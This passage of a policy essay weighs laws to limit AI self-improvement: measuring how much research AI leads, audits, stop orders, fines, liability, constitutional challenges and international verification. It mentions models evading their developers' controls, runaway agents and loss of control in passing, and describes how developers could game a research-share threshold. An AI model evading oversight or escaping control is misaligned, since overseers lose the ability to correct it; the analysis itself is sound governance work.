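The mathematics is correct, but it concerns a test that must give the right answer for every possible program. A regulator has to judge only the systems that developers submit, and can refuse to decide. A law could require the developer to show that a particular system complies, and forbid any system for which the developer can't. Such a law would forbid the Goldbach program because its author couldn't prove that the search never ends. It would also forbid some harmless programs.

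Developers can often avoid that drawback through better design. If the logs are on another computer and the program has no permission to change them, the inspector only has to check the permission and doesn't need to know whether T finishes. This is much easier than predicting everything the program might do. Engineers can also stop every run after a fixed time, so nobody has to know what the program would have done if it had run for ever.

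This reply works well for a specific rule about logs or network access. But a list of permissions can't settle whether a system "will not harm humans", because that depends on what people ask the system to do and how they use the results. However, this difficulty comes from the world's complexity and from how little anyone understands about trained models, and it would exist without Rice's theorem.

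Self-improvement makes the developer's task harder because evidence about one version may not apply to the next. A law requiring a new assessment of every version would in effect impose a waiting period.

### If the law applied when AI led half of the research

Suppose a statute requires a developer to get approval before continuing its research once AI "leads" half of that research. "Leads" has Anthropic's meaning here, so a person still approves the work. Anthropic's published estimate for August was 26%, so a company could plausibly reach that threshold soon.

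The statute must first define what "half" is a share of. The table describes one month at an invented laboratory, with each task counted as the hours a skilled person would need to do it.

| Kind of work | Tasks | Led by AI | Hours per task | Total hours | Hours led by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small code fixes | 600 | 420 | 2 | 1,200 | 840 |
| Experiments | 300 | 90 | 20 | 6,000 | 1,800 |
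| Research projects | 100 | 5 | 100 | 10,000 | 500 |
| **All work** | **1,000** | **515 (51.5%)** | | **17,200** | **3,140 (18.3%)** |

The laboratory is over the limit if the law counts tasks but far below it if the law counts hours. It could also get below the limit by recording the same work differently. If it recorded the code fixes in batches of ten and AI still led 70% of the batches, it would have 460 tasks and AI would lead 137 of them, or 29.8%.

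The result also depends on the rater. The two published figures imply that AI collaborates on roughly 64% of the work at Anthropic without leading it. A more generous rater who moved three eighths of that work into the "leads" category would raise the share that AI leads from 26% to 50%. Anthropic used its own models as raters when the result had no legal consequences. Under the statute, every developer would have a reason to prefer a strict rater, or to have a person rewrite a few lines of each task so that the AI no longer "led" it.

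An outside auditor can correct for much of this. The auditor should build the list of tasks from the code repository, the computing records and the agents' transcripts, because the company's own list might leave some out. The auditor should also use a unit that the statute fixed in advance.

Suppose the company's model rates 45% of tasks as led by AI. The auditor randomly selects 400 of those and 400 of the rest, and two people rate each task without seeing the model's answer. They agree with the model on 95% of the tasks it rated as led by AI, but find that AI also led 15% of the others. The corrected share is

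0.45 × 0.95 + 0.55 × 0.15 = 0.51

The company reported 45%, but the best estimate is 51%. If each rater spends half an hour per task, the check takes 800 hours, which is feasible for a frontier developer.

The result still doesn't prove a breach. The auditor looked at a sample, with a margin of error of about two percentage points either way, so the true share could be 49%. The statute has to say who bears the burden of proof, because the company will probably win if the regulator must prove that AI leads at least half of the research, but will lose if it must itself prove that the share is below half.

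The share is also only a rough guide to danger. In the invented laboratory, AI leads just five of the 100 research projects, but one of those five could be a new training method for every later model. The 50% figure would make more sense as a trigger for closer inspection, starting with those five projects, than as a cutoff where one or two percentage points decide whether the research may continue.

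## Enforcing a limit: orders, penalties, liability and other countries

If an inspector proves that a developer used its new model on the successor's training code during a waiting period, the law can order the developer to stop, fine it, punish the people in charge or let victims sue. These remedies work reasonably well for faulty products but less well for self-improvement, because a breach may hurt nobody until much later, and the harm could be more than any company can pay for.

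### Orders to stop

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets it demand information, and Forkast reports that it has sent such requests to over 30 AI companies. It can also evaluate a model itself under Article 92. Article 93 then lets it require the provider to meet its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

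An order to withdraw a model from the market has no effect on a model the developer keeps in-house. The power to demand risk reduction is more useful here, but it depends on an evaluation that raises serious concerns about a model the Act covers. The developer would argue that the Act doesn't cover an unreleased successor.

Under the draft bill that Anthropic took to Congress in October, a US federal judge could suspend a model only for an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then bring the case to the judge.

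An Anthropic spokesperson, quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, called these "sensible policies". Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* objects that the laboratories could pay their own evaluators. The draft forbids linking the payment to the result, but a laboratory could still hire a more lenient evaluator next time.

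The larger problem is what triggers an order. If Commerce asked a judge to stop the developer that broke the waiting period, the judge would ask what harm was imminent, and nobody would know of any. Even the attack on Hugging Face would have been a hard case, because it killed no one and $1 billion in damage would be difficult to show.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same two figures but covers more causes, including chemical and nuclear weapons, and theft or extortion by a model without meaningful human oversight. It also treats loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident, even if no one is hurt. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It lets the responsible official raise that threshold but not lower it as algorithms improve, which would weaken the bill over time.

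The US government has already blocked access to frontier models under existing law. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that export-control restrictions cut off access to two Anthropic models on 12 June 2026. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Export controls don't need a judge's approval, so they can work fast, but they are easier to misuse. Anthropic's draft would probably prevent a repeat because it leaves suspensions to Commerce and the judge, though the company has an obvious interest in that clause.

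A limit on self-improvement needs an order triggered by the breach itself. For example, the agency could freeze a project for 14 days on evidence of unapproved changes, but would need a judge's approval to extend the freeze. The order should cover the model's weights, the running training jobs and any data the model has produced for its successor. The Sanders-Casar bill goes further by creating a department that could order companies to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

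### Penalties for a company with $40 billion in turnover

The maximum penalties in current laws and bills differ greatly. The table applies them to a hypothetical developer with annual worldwide turnover of $40 billion.

| Law or bill | Penalty | For this company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned practices | Up to 7% of turnover | $2.8 billion |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Up to 3% of turnover | $1.2 billion |
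| California's SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | About 13 minutes of turnover |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025 Senate bill) | At least $1 million a day | At least $60 million for 60 days |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Prison, forfeiture, forced dissolution | Possibly the whole company |

These laws penalise different things, and none of those in force contains a waiting period. For example, SB 53 penalises a developer that fails to publish or follow its safety framework or to report an incident. But the amounts show how large a penalty each legislature thought would change a large company's behaviour.

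A company that weighs only money will break a rule if the gain exceeds the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Suppose breaking the waiting period is worth $500 million to this developer. A fine of $1.2 billion would deter the developer only if the chance of detection were above 42%. SB 53's maximum wouldn't be enough even if detection were certain, unless a court counted the breach as more than 500 violations. If the regulator relied on 17 random audits and one change in 1,000 was illegal, the chance of detection would be 1.7%, and the fine would have to be about $29 billion to deter the breach. Better inspection therefore matters at least as much as a higher maximum fine.

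Prison changes decision-makers' incentives because they can't pass the sentence on to shareholders. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, certain decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly break the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar compare this to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is weakened by the fact that superintelligence is harder to recognise than a bomb. Because its definition is so uncertain, the threat of 20 years in prison would also deter researchers from lawful work.

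Severe personal penalties also discourage people from reporting their own mistakes. Competition authorities deal with this in price-fixing cases by offering leniency to the first participant who comes forward, and a law on self-improvement could do the same. The Standard reports that the bill also includes a 10-year ban from the AI industry. The ban may be the more practical penalty, since judges would impose it more readily than a long prison sentence and it would still end most careers in frontier AI.

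The sponsors call their heaviest penalty for companies the "corporate death penalty". According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, a company would have to dissolve, lose its charter and permanently stop doing business. A government might hesitate to do this to a developer whose models run in hospitals and banks, and the penalty will deter very little if nobody expects the government to enforce it. Dissolution alone could also let a competitor acquire the weights and hire the staff. The bill's provision for forfeiting assets and intellectual property linked to a violation deals with the weights, but not the staff.

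### Copied weights and finished training runs

A company that pays a fine still has the model, but a court can also order it to delete what it built unlawfully. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app, delete facial-recognition models trained on users' photos without proper consent. A statute could apply the same remedy to a successor built in breach of a ban, and to any later model trained on that successor's answers. If a company broke a waiting period, it might be enough to bar it from using the successor for as long as the time it gained.

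Deleting a model doesn't erase what the researchers learned, so they can repeat a successful training method for less money the second time. Deletion also works only if the court can find every copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. If a thief has copied the model or the developer has published it, no court order can undo that.

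Orders to stop a training run are much more useful early than late. If a run takes 29 days and the regulator stops it on day 7, three quarters of the training never happens. But the regulator can act that early only if the developer has to register the run before it begins.

### Who pays for the harm

Suppose the hospital's booking agent wrongly cancels an urgent appointment and a patient suffers $1 million in harm. A court finds the developer of the underlying model 30% responsible, the vendor 50% and the hospital 20%. The vendor is bankrupt. If each party owes only its own share, the patient gets $500,000. If the law makes them jointly liable, the patient can collect the whole sum from the model developer or the hospital, and whichever pays has to pursue the others for their shares.

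Joint liability favours the victim and gives large developers a reason to check who builds on their models. It may also lead them to refuse small customers or demand contracts that shift the cost back to customers. The EU has chosen joint liability for defective products. Its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software. Injured people must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but they don't have to prove fault.

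American proposals on developer liability conflict. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, as National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* describes it, would make developers liable when their AI causes harm through conduct that would be unlawful if a person did it. This resembles Ohm's substitution of "employee" for "agent", and it could avoid having to prove that someone at OpenAI intended the break-in. By contrast, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would shield developers from liability for "critical harms" they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Brakel, of the Future of Life Institute, opposes any such shield.

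A company can't lose more than it owns, so it ignores the part of a possible harm that it could never pay for. The economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment proof problem" in 1986. Liability is therefore already weakest as an incentive to prevent the worst harms, and a shield for those harms would remove it.

For example, say a company worth $100 billion runs a project with a 1% yearly chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. A precaution costing $5 billion a year would cut that chance to 0.2%. On average it would prevent $8 billion in harm a year (0.8% of $1 trillion), so it is worth taking. But the owners can lose at most $100 billion, so the precaution saves them only $0.8 billion a year, and they won't pay for it. Strict liability doesn't fix this, because the company still couldn't pay the extra damages it would owe.

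Khanna proposes to address this with a bill that, Stan reports, would require AI companies to have extensive liability insurance before they release a model. If the company in the example had to insure the full $1 trillion, the precaution would reduce a fairly priced premium by about $8 billion and pay for itself. If it had to insure $20 billion, the premium would fall by only $160 million.

No private insurer is likely to offer $1 trillion of cover for a risk with almost no claims history. The United States met a similar problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and its later amendments, reactor operators buy the private insurance they can get, and after a serious accident they all contribute to a shared pool. Congress decides what to do about harm beyond the pool. Sharing costs gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety, which would suit an industry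 with a handful of frontier developers. But the Act also limits operators' liability, which is a subsidy because the public bears the largest risks.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed making companies pay damages for disasters they nearly caused. If an incident did $1 million in damage but the same conduct had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, the court would add $100 million in punitive damages, which is the expected value of the larger harm. The company would then pay for the risk while it still has the money. The proposal's weakness is that expert witnesses could disagree about the probability by a factor of a hundred, and juries would have little basis for choosing between them.

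Insurance that starts at release would also not cover the vendor's autumn project or any other model that a company uses only in-house. A drafter who wants liability to affect self-improvement should require insurance from the start of training.

### Promises in place of law

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

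A company can withdraw a promise when keeping it hurts its business. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed it to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That reasoning is understandable and also a good argument for a law, because a rule that binds every competitor doesn't put the careful ones at a disadvantage.

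OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, and Anthropic later delayed its next pretraining run. Sanders's office was therefore too sweeping when it complained in September that none of the companies had taken "meaningful steps" to back up their earlier statements about pausing. But OpenAI and Anthropic chose how long their pauses lasted and could have ended them at any time.

Other laws sometimes make promises enforceable. California's case against OpenAI relies partly on the company's assurances about safety, and National Law Review advises companies to keep their public statements consistent with their internal records. This encourages honesty, but it also gives lawyers a reason to recommend promising less. The FRONTIER Act would stop large developers from staying silent by requiring them to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They could still weaken the framework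 if they published a justification within 30 days, so Anthropic could have dropped its pledge under this bill by explaining why.

### Challenges in American courts

Developers would probably challenge a strict law under the First Amendment by arguing that code is speech, and past rulings give them some support. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs online, and a federal appeals court held that the Constitution protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, regardless of any ideas it expressed.

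Under *Corley*, a restriction must serve a substantial government interest unrelated to the content of the speech, and can't restrict much more speech than necessary. A ban on letting a model retrain its successor unaided should pass this test, since running a training program is mainly conduct rather than speech. A ban on publishing weights is less certain to pass. Weights are numbers that nobody can read as ideas, but publishing them helps researchers communicate. A ban on publishing papers about self-improvement would be the hardest to defend.

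Reporting duties can also raise free speech problems. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. A duty to publish test results or count incidents is safer because those are facts. Requiring developers to publish their opinion of how likely their model is to cause a catastrophe is closer to what the court rejected.

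Anthropic has already brought one First Amendment case against the federal government. In its complaint, quoted by Sherwood News, the company accuses the government of punishing it for "protected speech". According to Faegre Drinker, Anthropic won a preliminary victory on 26 March 2026 in its challenge to being labelled a supply-chain risk to national security. The case concerns retaliation and doesn't settle whether a model's code is speech, but it does suggest that an agency with the power to stop a laboratory should have to give reasons that a judge can review.

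State laws face a second challenge, federal pre-emption, in which federal law overrides them. Congress can pre-empt state laws by passing a statute, but a president can't do so by executive order alone. Anthropic's draft bill would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) notes that Executive Order 14365 and the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force remain in place, so the administration can still challenge particular state laws in court.

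Without a federal statute to rely on, the administration could argue that a state law unfairly burdens commerce between states. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs even though nearly all the pork came from other states. A state law regulating models sold to the state's residents would therefore probably survive such a challenge, though a law regulating training that happens entirely in another state would be more vulnerable.

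In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to federal agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. If Congress wants an agency to decide what counts as a frontier model or as human approval, the statute should expressly give the agency that power.

### Congress after the November elections

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, and AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) expects many new AI bills. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need some Republican support, and Trump can veto whatever passes. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* quotes him as being "100% in favor of Super Intelligence".

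According to National Law Review, these conditions favour bipartisan bills such as the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, or provisions attached to spending and defence bills that Congress has to pass. The News International reported in October that Senate Majority Leader John Thune was drafting a bill on catastrophic risk with Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz. A ban on recursive self-improvement and the broad override of state law that the White House wanted both have much worse prospects.

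Congressional committees can act without the president. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. The companies can ignore that request, but the committees will have subpoena power from January. They could use it to find out how many changes to a training method a person had actually reviewed, which anyone drafting a legal limit needs to know.

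### If one country holds back

Critics argue that national limits will just move the work abroad, because a company could relocate its training or a foreign rival could take the lead. A statute can address relocation by applying to every company that is based or sells in the country that passes it, wherever the company's chips are. But it can't bind a foreign developer that doesn't sell there.

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, treats the choice as a game between two players, such as companies or countries, who each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting it brings a benefit of 1 to that player alone, but also causes expected damage of r, which both players suffer equally. The table gives one player's payoff in each case.

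| | Both start | Only this player starts | Only the other starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1/4, risks add up | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| r = 3/4, risks add up | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 |
| r = 3/2, risks add up | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |
| r = 3/2, risks don't add up | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |

When the risks add up, starting changes a player's own payoff by 1 − r, whatever the other player does. If r is below 1/2, both players start and both are better off. If r is between 1/2 and 1, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by starting but both would prefer that neither did. Only in this range does a treaty have to force the players to act against their immediate interests. If r is above 1, starting hurts the player who does it, so neither starts, even without an agreement.

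The last row assumes that a second project adds no danger, which would be true if self-improving AI either always ended in disaster or never did, whoever built it. A player who expects the other to start should then start too, since holding back wouldn't prevent the damage. If each expects the other to hold back, both hold back. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles alone, but if one is already burning them, the other is no safer for going without.

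In this version, holding back is a player's better choice if the probability that the other will also hold back is above 1/r. That threshold is about 67% when r = 3/2 and 10% when r = 10. A government that believes self-improvement is more dangerous therefore needs less proof that its rival will hold back.

The game leaves out the harm of falling behind a rival who succeeds. If that lowers the payoff of the player who held back by a further 1, the confidence needed at r = 3/2 rises from 67% to 80%. Governments can also disagree about r. Trump's statements suggest he thinks it is low, and no treaty can make a government fear something it considers harmless. Conitzer adds that the choice may not be a single decision, although a clearly defined red line could make it one.

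### Open models, chips and verification

How long one country can wait depends on its lead, and Amodei estimates that the American lead over China is short. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are not far behind either. In late September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its widely used index of model ability. Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, then the leading open-weight model. These figures exclude unreleased models at the largest laboratories, so the gap may be wider among the systems that matter most for self-improvement.

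Chip controls can protect the lead without China's agreement, because American companies design most of the best chips. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that a House committee voted 42–0 for the Chip Security Act, which aims to keep advanced chips from reaching China, and that prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers there. If each chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, those servers would hold about 62,500 chips, enough to perform 10²⁵ useful operations in less than five days. The government has also allowed some chip sales to China, and WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) says that Democrats have begun investigating the approvals.

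Any agreement between rivals would need a way to detect cheating. Large data centres are hard to hide because of their power supply and cooling, and chips can be built to confirm their location. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are training. An inspector could then rerun short stretches of the declared training and check that they lead from one snapshot to the next. Brakel wants governments to invest in such hardware now so it is ready for a future deal between China and the United States.

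These methods measure only computing power. Two rival countries would therefore probably have to agree to limit compute, even though it is a poor measure of self-improvement, and leave human approval to their own inspectors.

A draft agreement that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025 takes roughly this approach. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the Sanders-Casar threshold. Members would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in a declared, monitored facility. The agreement would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. The research ban would cover self-improvement more directly than the compute limit, but it would be the hardest part to inspect and, in the United States,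 to defend in court.

Diplomacy is at a much earlier stage. Reuters reported that after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. The incident channel could prevent one country from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't limit what either side builds. On 28 September, several heads of state issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. The call creates no duties, but Brakel welcomed it as the first time heads of state had recognised that companies can't manage the risks alone.

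### Limits that one country can adopt alone

A limit makes sense without an international agreement if the harm it prevents at home outweighs the progress lost. Many of the less burdensome measures pass that test whatever other countries do.

| Limit | Does it work in one country alone? |
|---|---|
| Restricted access, containment and incident reports | Yes. They prevent break-ins by the country's own agents |
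| Protection of weights against theft | Yes. It also preserves the lead |
| Human approval of changes to training methods | Yes, as long as reviews take little time |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Only while the country has a lead to spend |
| Ban on self-improvement or a long pause | Only if the country would lose by going ahead alone. Otherwise it needs an agreement |
| Ban on publishing powerful weights | Partly. It can't stop foreign developers from publishing theirs |

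The EU has somewhat more power to enforce limits on AI than the size of its own AI industry would suggest, because foreign developers want to sell there. It can require them to test and document a model before they sell it in the EU, but it has little power over a model they keep in their own country.

A legislature that fears its country will lose its lead could adopt a short waiting period now and have a longer one start when a rival country accepts a comparable limit. This shows the rival what it would gain by agreeing. However, an administration that opposed the longer wait could refuse to recognise any foreign limit as comparable. The statute should therefore specify what evidence is enough, such as chip registers and inspectors' access to declared data centres.
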